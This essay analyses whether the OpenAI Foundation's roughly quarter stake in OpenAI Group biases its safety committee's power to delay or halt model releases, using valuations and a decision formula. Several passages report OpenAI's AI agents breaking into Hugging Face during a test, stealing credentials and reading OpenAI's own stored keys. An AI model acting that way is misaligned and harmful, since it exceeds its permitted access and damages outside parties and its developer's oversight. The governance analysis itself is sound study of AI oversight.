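# Can a foundation whose wealth depends on an AI company veto that company's releases on safety grounds?

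## The veto, its holder and the holder's wealth

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit corporation that controls OpenAI Group, the company that develops and sells ChatGPT and the models behind it. A small group of the Foundation's directors, the Safety and Security Committee, holds the safety veto, which is the power to require safeguards before OpenAI Group releases a model, or to delay or halt the release. The Foundation also owns about a quarter of OpenAI Group. That stake and the Foundation's rights to more shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Together they make up almost all of the endowment that funds its charitable work.

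Suppose OpenAI Group has finished a new model, tests have revealed a danger that some of the engineers believe they can contain, and the committee must decide whether to allow the release. If it agrees and the model sells, the shares rise and the Foundation, to which the committee belongs, has more to spend on medical research and grants. If it refuses, customers may go to a competitor and the shares may fall, leaving the Foundation poorer. The Foundation's stake could therefore influence the committee even if no member owns shares. Can a committee in that position refuse when it should, and how could an attorney general or an outside analyst tell if it had failed to?

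### Control and money as separate holdings

The Foundation, legally named OpenAI, Inc., is the original OpenAI. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. Like other charities, it has no shareholders and may not hand its earnings to private persons. Its directors owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and its public beneficiaries. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the California memorandum for short, sets this out. In it, OpenAI and the state agreed on conditions for the company's restructuring.

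OpenAI Group is the business, in which investors and employees hold shares. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also binds its directors to a stated public purpose, here the same mission as the Foundation's. But the board of such a company decides for itself how to weigh the public's interests against the shareholders', as the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim points out in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*.

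The Foundation controls this business through its Class N stock. While the Foundation holds that stock, only its board can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and the board can also remove them. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its public purpose, to sell itself or its material assets, to issue more Class N stock, or, with an exception for one class of shares, to create other stock that can vote on directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock. The California memorandum calls the power to appoint directors the Foundation's "sole" power but doesn't use that word for the power to remove them, which leaves open the possibility that other shareholders can remove a director too.

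The Foundation's money comes from ordinary shares in OpenAI, which gain or lose value in the same proportion as Microsoft's. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that the Foundation held 26 percent of the company at the close of the restructuring, compared with roughly 27 percent for Microsoft and 47 percent for employees, former employees and other investors. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive further shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

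The Foundation could hold either its Class N stock or its ordinary shares without the other. If it sold all its ordinary shares and bought government bonds, it would still appoint OpenAI Group's board, since the California memorandum makes control depend on the Class N stock and sets no minimum of ordinary shares. The value of its endowment would then hardly change when the committee blocked a release. If it instead gave up the Class N stock and kept its 26 percent stake, it would be in about the same position as Microsoft, with a large investment in the company and no right to choose its directors. OpenAI proposed something close to this in December 2024. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from a coalition of the restructuring's critics, describes that first plan as a typical public benefit corporation alongside an entirely separate nonprofit devoted to philanthropy.

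The votes that elect directors come with the Foundation's Class N stock, so its 26 percent stake is almost entirely a claim on money. Ebrahim writes that with this stake the nonprofit has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. That would follow if the votes came with ordinary shares, as they do at most companies. Because the two holdings are separate, the Foundation could have had control without a large stake, which would have avoided the possible conflict. When OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, it gave a separate reason for also making it a large shareholder: "better resources" for its work.

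### What the committee may do

The safety veto comes from a board resolution and a contract, not directly from either kind of stock. On 15 September 2024 the nonprofit's board, by unanimous written consent, gave the committee authority over safety and security across OpenAI, and paragraphs 9 to 11 of the California memorandum carry that authority into the new structure.

Paragraph 9 makes the committee a body of the Foundation, not of OpenAI Group, and gives it the task of "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of the whole enterprise as it develops and deploys models. Oversight alone would only let the committee inspect and comment, so the paragraph also requires the two entities to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. If OpenAI Group's directors ignored the committee, the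 Foundation could use its Class N stock to replace them.

Paragraph 10 covers the chair's access to information. The chair must be a director of the Foundation and may not be a director of OpenAI Group. He may still attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and he receives the same information as its directors, including any additional information relevant to safety and security.

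Paragraph 11 states the veto most plainly. The committee can require mitigation measures, up to halting the release of a model, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Risk thresholds are levels of danger that a developer sets in advance. A model that falls below them, or has the prescribed safeguards, may normally be released. The committee can therefore block a model that satisfies the written policy, which lets it act on a danger that nobody foresaw when drafting the thresholds. This discretion also makes the committee harder to check from outside. If the committee only applied a rule, an analyst could compare the rule with the test results. When its judgment goes beyond the rule, the analyst has much less to compare, so improper influence would be harder to see.

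The memorandum leaves some gaps. OpenAI must give the approval contract to the attorney general but does not have to publish it. Paragraph 11 refers to releases. Whether the committee can also stop a training run or the internal use of an unreleased model presumably depends on how the contract treats "development". The Foundation's full board gives the committee its authority and could presumably narrow it. The Foundation only has to give the attorney general advance notice of any material change.

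The committee's chair has described its power more mildly than the memorandum does. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel...*, O'Brien (2025) quotes him as saying that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", which is weaker than a veto. But Delaware's attorney general, who ran a parallel review, also described the committee as able to stop a new product's release (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). On a question of formal authority, the two states' documents carry more weight than a phrase in an interview.

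### Who sits on the committee

Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired the committee since September 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the other members at that time were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general who had led US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. The committee still had four members in November 2025, according to O'Brien.

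Paul Christiano joined them on 9 September 2026. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. From 2017 to 2021 he led alignment research at OpenAI, where he contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgments of their answers. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement names only Kolter and Christiano as members, so listing five current members assumes that D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman have stayed. The heads of two financial companies, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, had joined both boards in July 2026, but the OpenAI Foundation did not mention the committee when it introduced them.

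Christiano also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office that evaluates frontier models. According to a footnote to the announcement of his appointment, he will recuse himself "as a Senior Technical Advisor" from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. That title belongs to his government post, so the recusal presumably applies only there and leaves him free to vote on the committee. If it applied to the committee too, it would bar him from the work the committee does. The announcement does not provide for recusal over the Foundation's own financial interest, and it is hard to see how it could, since every committee member is a director of the Foundation.

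In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three, numbers he calls subjective. He also writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he counts slowing development among the measures a developer can take. One member of the committee therefore joined with a stated willingness to slow development, whatever effect the endowment has on the committee's judgment.

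Which committee members sit on OpenAI Group's board also matters, because its directors have a business to run. Kolter is not on that board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining both boards, but the Foundation announced him as a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group, and it is the better authority on its own appointments. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were directors of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group at the time of the restructuring. If they still are, three of the committee's five members help direct the company whose releases they judge.

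Delaware and California both asked for more separation between the two boards than there was at the restructuring. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that Delaware required at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, to be off OpenAI Group's board within a year. Christiano's appointment appears to meet that condition. California's version requires the chair and one other "current" Foundation director to be off the board. If "current" means already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and one of the earlier directors would have had to leave OpenAI Group's board.

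### From nonprofit laboratory to recapitalization

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019, to raise money for its research, it created a for-profit subsidiary with capped profits. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft first invested $1 billion, and Ebrahim gives its cap as 100 times the initial investment. The nonprofit therefore had a financial interest in the business from the start. It held a residual claim, which is a right to whatever remains after those with prior claims have been paid. But the claim was remote, because at that cap Microsoft could collect as much as $100 billion on its first billion alone before the nonprofit received anything.

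OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May 2024, half a year after the nonprofit's board dismissed and then reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman. At first the committee only made recommendations to the full board. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led it, and Altman was a member. That September, Altman left, Kolter became chair, and the committee gained the authority to delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with any safety concerns.

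In late 2024 several investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that, as Ebrahim recounts, would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company without profit caps. OpenAI's plan of December 2024 would have separated the nonprofit from the business, but in May 2025 it dropped that plan and promised that the nonprofit would stay in control. After nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced the completed recapitalization on 28 October 2025, the day after the date on the California memorandum. This restructuring turned the capped-profit business into OpenAI Group and gave the Foundation ordinary shares and a warrant in place of its residual claim.

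Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But the nonprofit's financial position changed. Under the profit caps, a moderately successful product would have brought it little or nothing for a long time. Since October 2025, the Foundation's wealth has risen and fallen in proportion to OpenAI Group's value.

### Two arguments about the stake

One argument is that the stake biases the veto even if no director is corrupt. A refusal can cost the Foundation money for its charitable work. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports a pledge of $25 billion for health and for what the Foundation calls AI resilience, which includes making models safer and preparing for biological threats. A member who votes to hold a model back must weigh a harm that may never happen against Alzheimer's research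 that the Foundation could have funded. This is an institutional conflict of interest, in which an organisation's own finances, rather than a member's, could affect its judgment. Good character offers little protection, because the temptation to approve a release comes from a charitable motive. Members could accept a somewhat weaker safeguard or ask for one test fewer without suppressing any finding. OpenAI presents it as an advantage that the structure "directly links the OpenAI Foundation's resources to the long-term value" of the company, but on this argument that link is the problem. The overlap between the boards would make it worse. Ebrahim doubts that directors who sit on both can oversee themselves, and Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its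 values on the business.

The opposite argument compares the Foundation with the other possible owners, which are investment funds, corporate partners such as Microsoft, and employees who may wish to sell. These owners want a return, and many of them want it soon. The Foundation is a mission-locked owner, meaning that it is legally bound to a purpose and barred from distributing profits to private persons. It has no shareholders of its own and no deadline for returning capital. Its warrant depends on the share price fifteen years out. The charter's mission-only rule also requires safety decisions to be based on the mission alone, not on stockholders' financial interests. A delay of some months would be a small loss to such an owner, whereas a disaster after a hasty release could ruin both its endowment and its mission, so its financial interest would also favor caution. OpenAI's *Built to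 benefit everyone* similarly describes mission and commercial success as advancing together. Those who take this side can also point to foundation-owned companies, businesses controlled by nonprofit foundations, which are common in Denmark and Germany. They would add that taking the shares away from the Foundation would not remove commercial pressure, because the other shareholders would still want the release and would own more of the company.

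## How much a release is worth to the Foundation, and when that shifts the decision

Both arguments depend on how much money the Foundation could gain or lose. Its stake pushes the committee toward approval if the Foundation gains a lot from a release and loses little when the model does harm, and toward caution if it gains little and could lose nearly everything.

### The endowment and the grants

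The most detailed figures come from the Foundation's 2025 tax filing, which The New York Times obtained and described in early December 2026. According to EconoTimes, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares at the end of 2025. The total, $167 billion, is more than the assets of Harvard or the Gates Foundation and makes the Foundation the largest charity in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news article.

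The Foundation has so far spent very little of its endowment. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it holds. Nearly all of that went through one program for community organizations, which gave $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits, according to Observer. In 2024 the nonprofit granted $7.6 million and received $4,433 in contributions, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). With so few donations, it would have almost no other source of money if the shares collapsed.

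In March 2026 the Foundation's chair promised a large increase in spending. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) expected it to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, as part of a program that includes early spending toward its $25 billion pledge, which has no time frame. 凤凰网 reports that by early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

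The $26.8 billion in rights is presumably an estimate of the warrant's value. The warrant requires a tenfold rise in the share price, and OpenAI says the Foundation receives more equity the further the price rises beyond that. At the restructuring, OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26 percent stake at about $130 billion, which makes the whole company worth $500 billion. A tenfold rise would mean a company worth about $5 trillion, before counting any shares issued in the meantime. To value the warrant today, an accountant has to estimate how likely such a rise is, and a different estimate could change the figure by many billions.

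The equity figure is firmer, but it isn't cash either. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* notes that much of the endowment exists only on paper. The Foundation would have to find buyers before it could spend the money on grants, and selling a large part of the stake at once would probably push the price down.

### What investors have paid since

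OpenAI closed a funding round on 31 March 2026 with $122 billion in committed capital, at a post-money valuation of $852 billion (OpenAI, 2026). That valuation includes the new investment, so investors valued the existing company at $730 billion.

Not For Private Gain (2026) uses these figures to estimate what the Foundation now owns. If OpenAI Group issued new shares for the whole $122 billion, the new investors hold about a seventh of the company, and every earlier holder's percentage has shrunk by a seventh. The Foundation's 26 percent becomes 22.3 percent, worth about $190 billion. Its stake would be worth $221.5 billion, or 26 percent of $852 billion, only if the investors had bought all their shares from existing holders. The true percentage could be a little under 22.3, since OpenAI Group may also have issued shares to employees. Dilution at a fair price doesn't make the Foundation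 poorer, because it owns a smaller part of a company that has more cash.

OpenAI went back to investors in September 2026 to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By late October it had cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion, according to Dina's *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (2026). It closed the first part of the round at that price on 6 November, raising about $11 billion, according to Al Bayan's *«أوبن إيه آي» تواجه صعوبة في جمع 20 مليار دولار*. The rest has been harder to raise. In early December OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion and had given investors more time to decide, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). Some analysts think it may have to go below $1.25 trillion, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. So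 some investors have paid the $1.25 trillion price, but for less than 1 percent of the company.

At that price the Foundation's shares would be worth about $275 billion, assuming OpenAI Group had issued no other shares since March. This is more than twice their value at the restructuring, and it excludes the warrant, which has probably also risen in value.

The Foundation's percentage may fall further because OpenAI still loses money and has to keep selling shares. OpenAI has also proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5 percent stake. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't clarified whether its contribution would be new shares or existing ones, possibly the Foundation's. Issuing new shares would reduce the Foundation's stake from 22.3 percent to about 21 percent. Transferring the Foundation's own shares would reduce it to about 17 percent, and the Foundation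 would bear the whole cost.

### What a delay might cost

If the committee delays a model and the company's valuation falls by 0.5, 2 or 5 percent, the Foundation's loss is that drop multiplied by its share of the company.

| Assumed fall in valuation | Foundation's loss at $852 billion | Foundation's loss at $1.25 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $0.95 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 2% | $3.8 billion | $5.5 billion |
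| 5% | $9.5 billion | $13.8 billion |

At the March valuation, even the smallest loss is about as large as a full year's planned grants and more than twenty times what the Foundation gave away in 2025.

The three percentages are assumptions, because OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange and so have no daily price to compare before and after a delay. Investors set a price only when the company raises money, and by the next round too much else has changed to isolate the delay's effect. OpenAI filed for a stock market listing in June 2026 and now expects to list in the first half of 2027, Exame reports. Once it lists, an analyst could measure how the shares moved on the day OpenAI announced a delay, although the price would also reflect whatever the delay revealed about the model.

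If a delay pushed all of OpenAI Group's future profits back by one month and changed nothing else, an investor who expects 12 percent a year would pay about 1 percent less for the shares. The company would also have to fund another month of losses. It was on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to a report by The Information that CNA (2026) relayed. One month of that is about 0.4 percent of $852 billion. By this rough calculation, a one-month delay to the whole business would cost about 1.4 percent of the company's value.

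Customers keep paying for older models while a new one is held back, so a delay of a few weeks should cost well under 1 percent, unless customers leave for a competitor and stay there. To cost 5 percent, the delay would have to last for months or drive away many customers permanently.

The prices of 2026 are weak evidence that a short delay matters little. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. In August the company paused part of the training and testing of its model Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. Investors still paid a price in November that was 47 percent above March's. Exame attributed other investors' hesitation to OpenAI's losses, Anthropic's competing share sale and wider doubts about the returns on AI spending, and didn't mention a delayed release. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in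 the latest quarter, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. But the price might have been higher without the pause, and pausing training is different from refusing to release a finished product.

For comparison, OpenAI cut its asking price by 11 percent, from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. If the higher figure had been a real price, the Foundation would have lost about $33 billion on its shares, over three times the largest loss in the table at the March valuation. The committee could reasonably consider the effect of a short delay small compared with swings of this size.

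A refusal would probably cost more if it came while OpenAI was raising money. The company expects to use up another $40 billion in 2027, and it has told investors that revenue will triple that year to $105 billion. An investor who already doubts that forecast might withdraw on hearing that the committee had stopped the next model. If the round then failed, the loss could far exceed a few weeks' sales. Delaying the same model, with the same dangers, could therefore cost the Foundation far more in one month than in another.

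None of the losses in the table would force the Foundation to reduce its present grants. The planned $1 billion is about half a percent of $190 billion, and the $25 billion pledge is about 13 percent. After a loss of $9.5 billion, the Foundation could still fund the pledge seven times over. This weakens the bias argument somewhat, because a committee member who worries about medical research would have little reason to think that a short delay would reduce its funding.

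That could change if the Foundation spent faster. Not For Private Gain criticizes it for planning to spend under 1 percent of its endowment, when the law requires about 5 percent a year from private foundations, a category of charity with stricter rules. At 5 percent, the Foundation would spend $9.5 billion a year, and a $3.8 billion loss would reduce its grants by $190 million a year. At the present rate, the same loss would reduce them by about $20 million. The critics have a good case for faster spending, but it would also mean that refusing a release took more money from the Foundation's charitable work.

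### A rule for holding a model back

The direction in which the stake pushes depends on how the Foundation's possible gains and losses compare with the public's. A simple decision rule makes the comparison exact. It is an illustration, and nothing suggests that the committee calculates in this way. The rule uses seven quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the release leads to serious harm.
- *D* is the benefit to the public of releasing the model now.
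- *H* is the harm to the public if things go wrong.
- *v* is the value the company gains by releasing.
- *L* is the value the company loses if the harm occurs.
- *s* is the Foundation's stake, about 0.223.
- *w* is the weight the committee gives to a dollar of endowment, compared with a dollar's worth of benefit to the public.

*D*, *H*, *v* and *L* are in the same unit, such as billions of dollars. If the committee can choose a short delay, *D* and *v* include only what the public and the company would lose from that delay, and *H* and *L* include only the harm it would prevent.

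A committee with no financial stake in the company should hold a model back when the expected harm from releasing it exceeds the benefit to the public. If the benefit is *D* and there is a probability *p* of harm *H*, the committee should hold the model back when *p* exceeds *D/H*. For a benefit of 1 and a harm of 100, the threshold is 1 percent.

Now add the stake. A release makes the Foundation richer by *sv*, and the committee values this at *wsv*. If the harm occurs, the Foundation loses *sL*, which counts as *wsL*. The committee therefore compares a gain of *D + wsv* with an expected loss of *p* times (*H + wsL*), and it holds the model back when

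*p* > (*D + wsv*) / (*H + wsL*).

The rule assumes that the benefits occur whether or not the harm does. If the harm cancelled them, the thresholds would be slightly lower, but the stake would still shift the decision in the same direction.

The new threshold is a weighted average of *D/H*, the chance of harm at which the release stops being worthwhile for the public, and *v/L*, the chance at which it stops being worthwhile for the company's shareholders. The stake moves the committee's threshold from *D/H* toward *v/L*, and a larger *ws* moves it further. The stake therefore makes the committee laxer when *v/L* is greater than *D/H* and stricter when *v/L* is smaller.

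Let *D* be 1, *H* 100, *L* 50 and *ws* 1. If the company gains 2 from the release, the threshold rises from 1 percent to 3/150, or 2 percent, so the committee would accept twice the risk it would without the stake. If the company gains only 0.2, the threshold falls to 1.2/150, or 0.8 percent, and the stake makes the committee somewhat more careful.

A *ws* of 1 is a strong assumption. With a stake of 22.3 percent, it requires the committee to value a dollar of endowment about four and a half times as much as a dollar of public benefit. If the committee valued the two equally, *ws* would be 0.223 and the two thresholds would be 1.3 and 0.94 percent. If it followed the mission-only rule and gave the endowment no weight, *w* would be zero and the threshold would stay at 1 percent. The size of the endowment therefore doesn't establish a bias by itself, because the committee must also give the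 money some weight, in one way or another.

The table compares these two cases with three others. For each case, the last two columns give the chance of harm above which the committee would hold the model back.

| Case | *D* | *H* | *v* | *L* | *D/H* (no stake) | *v/L* (shareholders only) | Threshold if *w* = 1 | Threshold if *ws* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable release | 1 | 100 | 2 | 50 | 1% | 4% | 1.3% | 2% |
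| Release of little value to the company | 1 | 100 | 0.2 | 50 | 1% | 0.4% | 0.94% | 0.8% |
| Very large harm to outsiders | 1 | 1,000 | 2 | 50 | 0.1% | 4% | 0.14% | 0.29% |
| Harm mainly to the company | 1 | 5 | 2 | 50 | 20% | 4% | 9% | 5.5% |
| A competitor is about to release a similar model | 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 50 | 1% | 4% | 2.6% | 3.5% |

In the last case, another company is about to release a similar model, so the public will get most of the benefit and face most of the danger whatever OpenAI does. *D* and *H* both shrink, here to a tenth, and the threshold without a stake stays at 1 percent. But OpenAI could still lose customers by holding its model back. The Foundation's money then makes up a larger part of what is at issue, and with *ws* at 1 the threshold rises to 3.5 percent. The stake can therefore have its strongest effect when a member can honestly argue that a refusal would hardly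 protect anyone.

Outsiders would have difficulty seeing any of this. Nobody can measure the chance of a new kind of disaster to within half a percentage point, and two careful experts could easily differ by a factor of ten. A committee whose threshold had moved from 1 to 1.3 percent would still make the same decision in most cases, and in the rest it could defend its decision as a reasonable reading of the tests.

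### Harm to outsiders and the fear of ruin

The opposite argument relies on *L* being large enough that a disaster would ruin the Foundation along with the company. Microsoft held a similar stake at the restructuring and would lose a similar amount, but it would still have its other businesses. An investment fund with shares in hundreds of companies would lose only a small fraction of its assets. On this view, an owner with all its money in one company has more reason than other shareholders to fear a catastrophe.

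This is partly right, and the formula probably understates it by giving the same weight to a dollar gained and a dollar lost. For the Foundation they are hardly equal, because another $50 billion would add to money it isn't yet spending, whereas losing the whole endowment would end its grants. In the first case of the table, with *ws* at 1 for gains, the committee would have to count a lost dollar four times as heavily as a gained one to bring the threshold back down to 1 percent. A committee could plausibly give that much weight to losing the whole endowment.

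But the argument fails for the disasters that matter most, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. At the latest price, all of OpenAI Group's shareholders together could lose at most $1.25 trillion. If someone used a model to help start a pandemic that did $10 trillion of damage, shareholders would bear at most an eighth of that, even if the company went bankrupt, and other people would bear the rest. *H* grows with the possible harm, but *L* can't exceed the value of the company. Once *L* reaches that limit, the shareholders' threshold, *v/L*, stays the same as the possible harm grows, while a committee without a stake would demand a lower and lower chance of harm before it approved the release.

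In the third case in the table, the harm to the public is ten times as large as in the first, but the company still loses 50. Without a stake, the committee should block the release once the chance of disaster reaches 0.1 percent, but with *ws* at 1 it would accept a chance of nearly 0.3 percent. For the fear of ruin to cancel the effect of the stake, a lost dollar would have to count forty times as much as a gained one. The committee would hardly look reckless, because its threshold is still far below 1 percent, but it would be accepting almost three times as much risk of a very large disaster as it should.

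In practice *L* may be much smaller than the value of the company, since harm to outsiders costs shareholders something only if it leads to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers for the company. The attack on Hugging Face is a mild example. The agents copied private code and stole credentials, and OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible, as Not For Private Gain recounts. OpenAI realized this only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. If nobody had traced the attack to OpenAI, its reputation would not have suffered, though the damage to Hugging Face would have been the same. Even with the attack publicly known, OpenAI's price was higher in the autumn than in March.

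Owning a single company can even be a disadvantage here. A fund that owns a little of everything also owns part of the airlines, insurers and hospitals that a pandemic or a large cyberattack would damage, so it would bear some of the harm to outsiders itself. The Foundation doesn't own those companies, so its concern for the people harmed has to come from its mission, which is the *H* in the formula.

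Other dangers hurt the company more than the public. A model might embarrass OpenAI in front of its largest customers, or expose its trade secrets to competitors. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also got into OpenAI's research systems and read hundreds of the company's stored passwords and keys. For these dangers *L* is large and *H* is small, so the stake can make a committee stricter than the public interest requires. In the fourth case of the table, the public would be better off with the release even at a 19 percent chance of harm, but a committee with *ws* at 1 would hold the model back if the chance were above 5.5 percent.

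The Foundation's wealth could therefore make the committee cautious about scandals but lax about catastrophes. Whether delaying a model is a sign of independence depends on what kind of harm the committee feared. If the danger was mainly to OpenAI's reputation, a committee that cared only about money might have made the same decision. A costly delay to prevent harm to people who could never have traced it to OpenAI would be much better evidence of independence.

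The warrant gives the Foundation more reason to favor release, because a small rise in the share price increases the warrant's value by a larger percentage, while a disaster can at most make it worthless. The warrant also pays only if the share price has risen more than tenfold, so it makes a gamble with a small chance of enormous success worth more to the Foundation than a safer course with the same average result.

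If the Foundation sold some of its shares and bought other assets, *s* would fall, and both the temptation to release and the fear of ruin would shrink with it. The ratio *v/L* would stay the same but have less influence on the committee. The sale would bring the committee closer to the public's threshold for harms that fall on outsiders, but make it less strict about harms that fall mainly on the company, so whether the public would be safer depends on the danger. For someone who worries most about a catastrophe larger than the company, selling is the better choice. A stock market listing would make it easier.

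## How the Foundation's finances could influence the committee

No member of the committee gets richer when OpenAI's shares rise. A charity may not enrich its directors, so the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, gains nothing from the endowment whether he approves a release or blocks it. An executive with stock options, by contrast, has an obvious reason to want a launch. Anyone who thinks the endowment biases the veto has to explain why members would let money they can never receive affect their judgment.

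This objection implies that *w*, the weight on the endowment in the decision rule, is zero. It can be above zero only if the Foundation's wealth matters to the members, or to people they depend on, for some reason other than private gain.

### More money for the mission

A committee member who cares about curing diseases or AI resilience, two of the OpenAI Foundation's first programs, could see a higher share price as progress toward the mission and feel no conflict.

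OpenAI's statements encourage this view. When OpenAI announced the recapitalization, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote in a post quoted by The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the more the company succeeded, "the more the nonprofit's equity stake will be worth", and that the nonprofit would spend the money on philanthropy. TMTPost's Chinese news brief *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports that a Foundation spokesperson said in December 2026 that the shares would support the mission. Neither statement is about safety decisions. Taylor was explaining where the grants come from, and he didn't suggest that the committee should consider them when it judges a model. But a member who accepts his reasoning could easily apply it to those judgments.

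OpenAI's leaders also give a reason for releasing models that is unrelated to grants. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) present wide access to AI as the way to fulfil the mission, and one of their three goals is a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. A member who wants to approve a release can therefore cite the benefit to users without mentioning the endowment. This benefit is part of *D* in the decision rule, and even a committee with no financial stake should count it.

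However, a member who counts grants as part of the mission also has to count the victims of a dangerous model. The AI resilience program exists partly to reduce the dangers that the committee is there to prevent, so it would make little sense to fund the program by approving a model that made those dangers worse. A short delay also wouldn't reduce current grants. This argument is weakest when the danger is vague and members disagree about whether it exists, because the benefits of the medical research are then more definite than the danger.

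### People who rely on the grants

The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026. Not For Private Gain reports that Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder, leads the AI resilience program and that Jacob Trefethen, an experienced funder of health research, leads the work on diseases. If OpenAI's shares fell far enough, the two would have to drop projects. The directors on the committee presumably hear from them what a larger budget could achieve, and may not want to disappoint them.

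The Foundation's grants could reduce the outside criticism that reaches the committee. Researchers and nonprofits may be the first to object to a bad release, but those who receive or hope for a grant have a reason to stay silent. In late 2025, OpenAI introduced a $2 million program for research on the harms of AI. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, some observers called it "grantwashing" because small grants could draw researchers into conflicts of interest while the largest risks went unstudied.

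PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, accepted a $450,000 grant from the Foundation but stayed in Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organizations that criticizes the company. Its director told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant came with no limits on advocacy beyond the standard ones for charities. But PICO doesn't test AI models, and a laboratory that did might be more careful about offending the Foundation.

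The Foundation's finances probably put little pressure on the committee for now, because neither staff nor grant recipients vote on releases and a lower share price wouldn't threaten this year's grants. That could change once the Foundation has to sell shares to pay for larger grants it has promised, because it would want a high price when it sold. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* (2025), host Rob Wiblin raised the need to sell, and his guest, the litigator Tyler Whitmer, replied that financial engineering might raise the cash without reducing the stake. If that meant borrowing against the shares, a lender could demand repayment when the price fell, so delaying a release would threaten the grants directly if it lowered the price.

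### The board behind the committee

The committee is part of the Foundation's board, which also decides what to do with the endowment. A charity's directors have a duty to look after its assets, so a director who opposed a long delay could say he was protecting charitable property. The board could also influence the committee without overruling it, by appointing a more accommodating member when a seat came free or by leaving the committee short of staff. Committee members also take part in the board's other business, so they may discuss the Foundation's budget a week before they discuss a model's dangers.

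The directors' duty to protect the foundation's assets can also favor caution, since a disaster could destroy them. But a director who cared only about protecting the endowment would probably start by investing it in more than one company. The board would find it hard to weaken the veto openly because it owes California's attorney general notice, but it could put quieter pressure on the committee without notifying anyone.

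The board's most recent choice for the committee is evidence against such pressure. It appointed Paul Christiano, who thinks developers should slow down when necessary, although it could have chosen someone less likely to object to a release. The OpenAI Foundation praised him as "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

### Shared directors and outside businesses

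Not For Private Gain counted ten Foundation directors in September 2026, nine of whom also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Adding Christiano, who has no vote at OpenAI Group, makes it nine of eleven if nobody else has joined or left. Not For Private Gain also lists business ties for six of the original ten. The table assumes that Christiano's arrival is the only change to the committee.

| Foundation director | On the committee? | Votes on OpenAI Group's board? | Business tie listed by Not For Private Gain |
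|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter | Yes, chair | No | None |
| Paul Christiano | Yes | No, observer | Joined after the count |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Yes | Heads Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | Yes | None |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | Yes | None |
| Bret Taylor | No | Yes | Heads Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | No | Yes | Has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
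| Adebayo Ogunlesi | No | Yes | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-center fund |
| David Vélez | No | Yes | Heads Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
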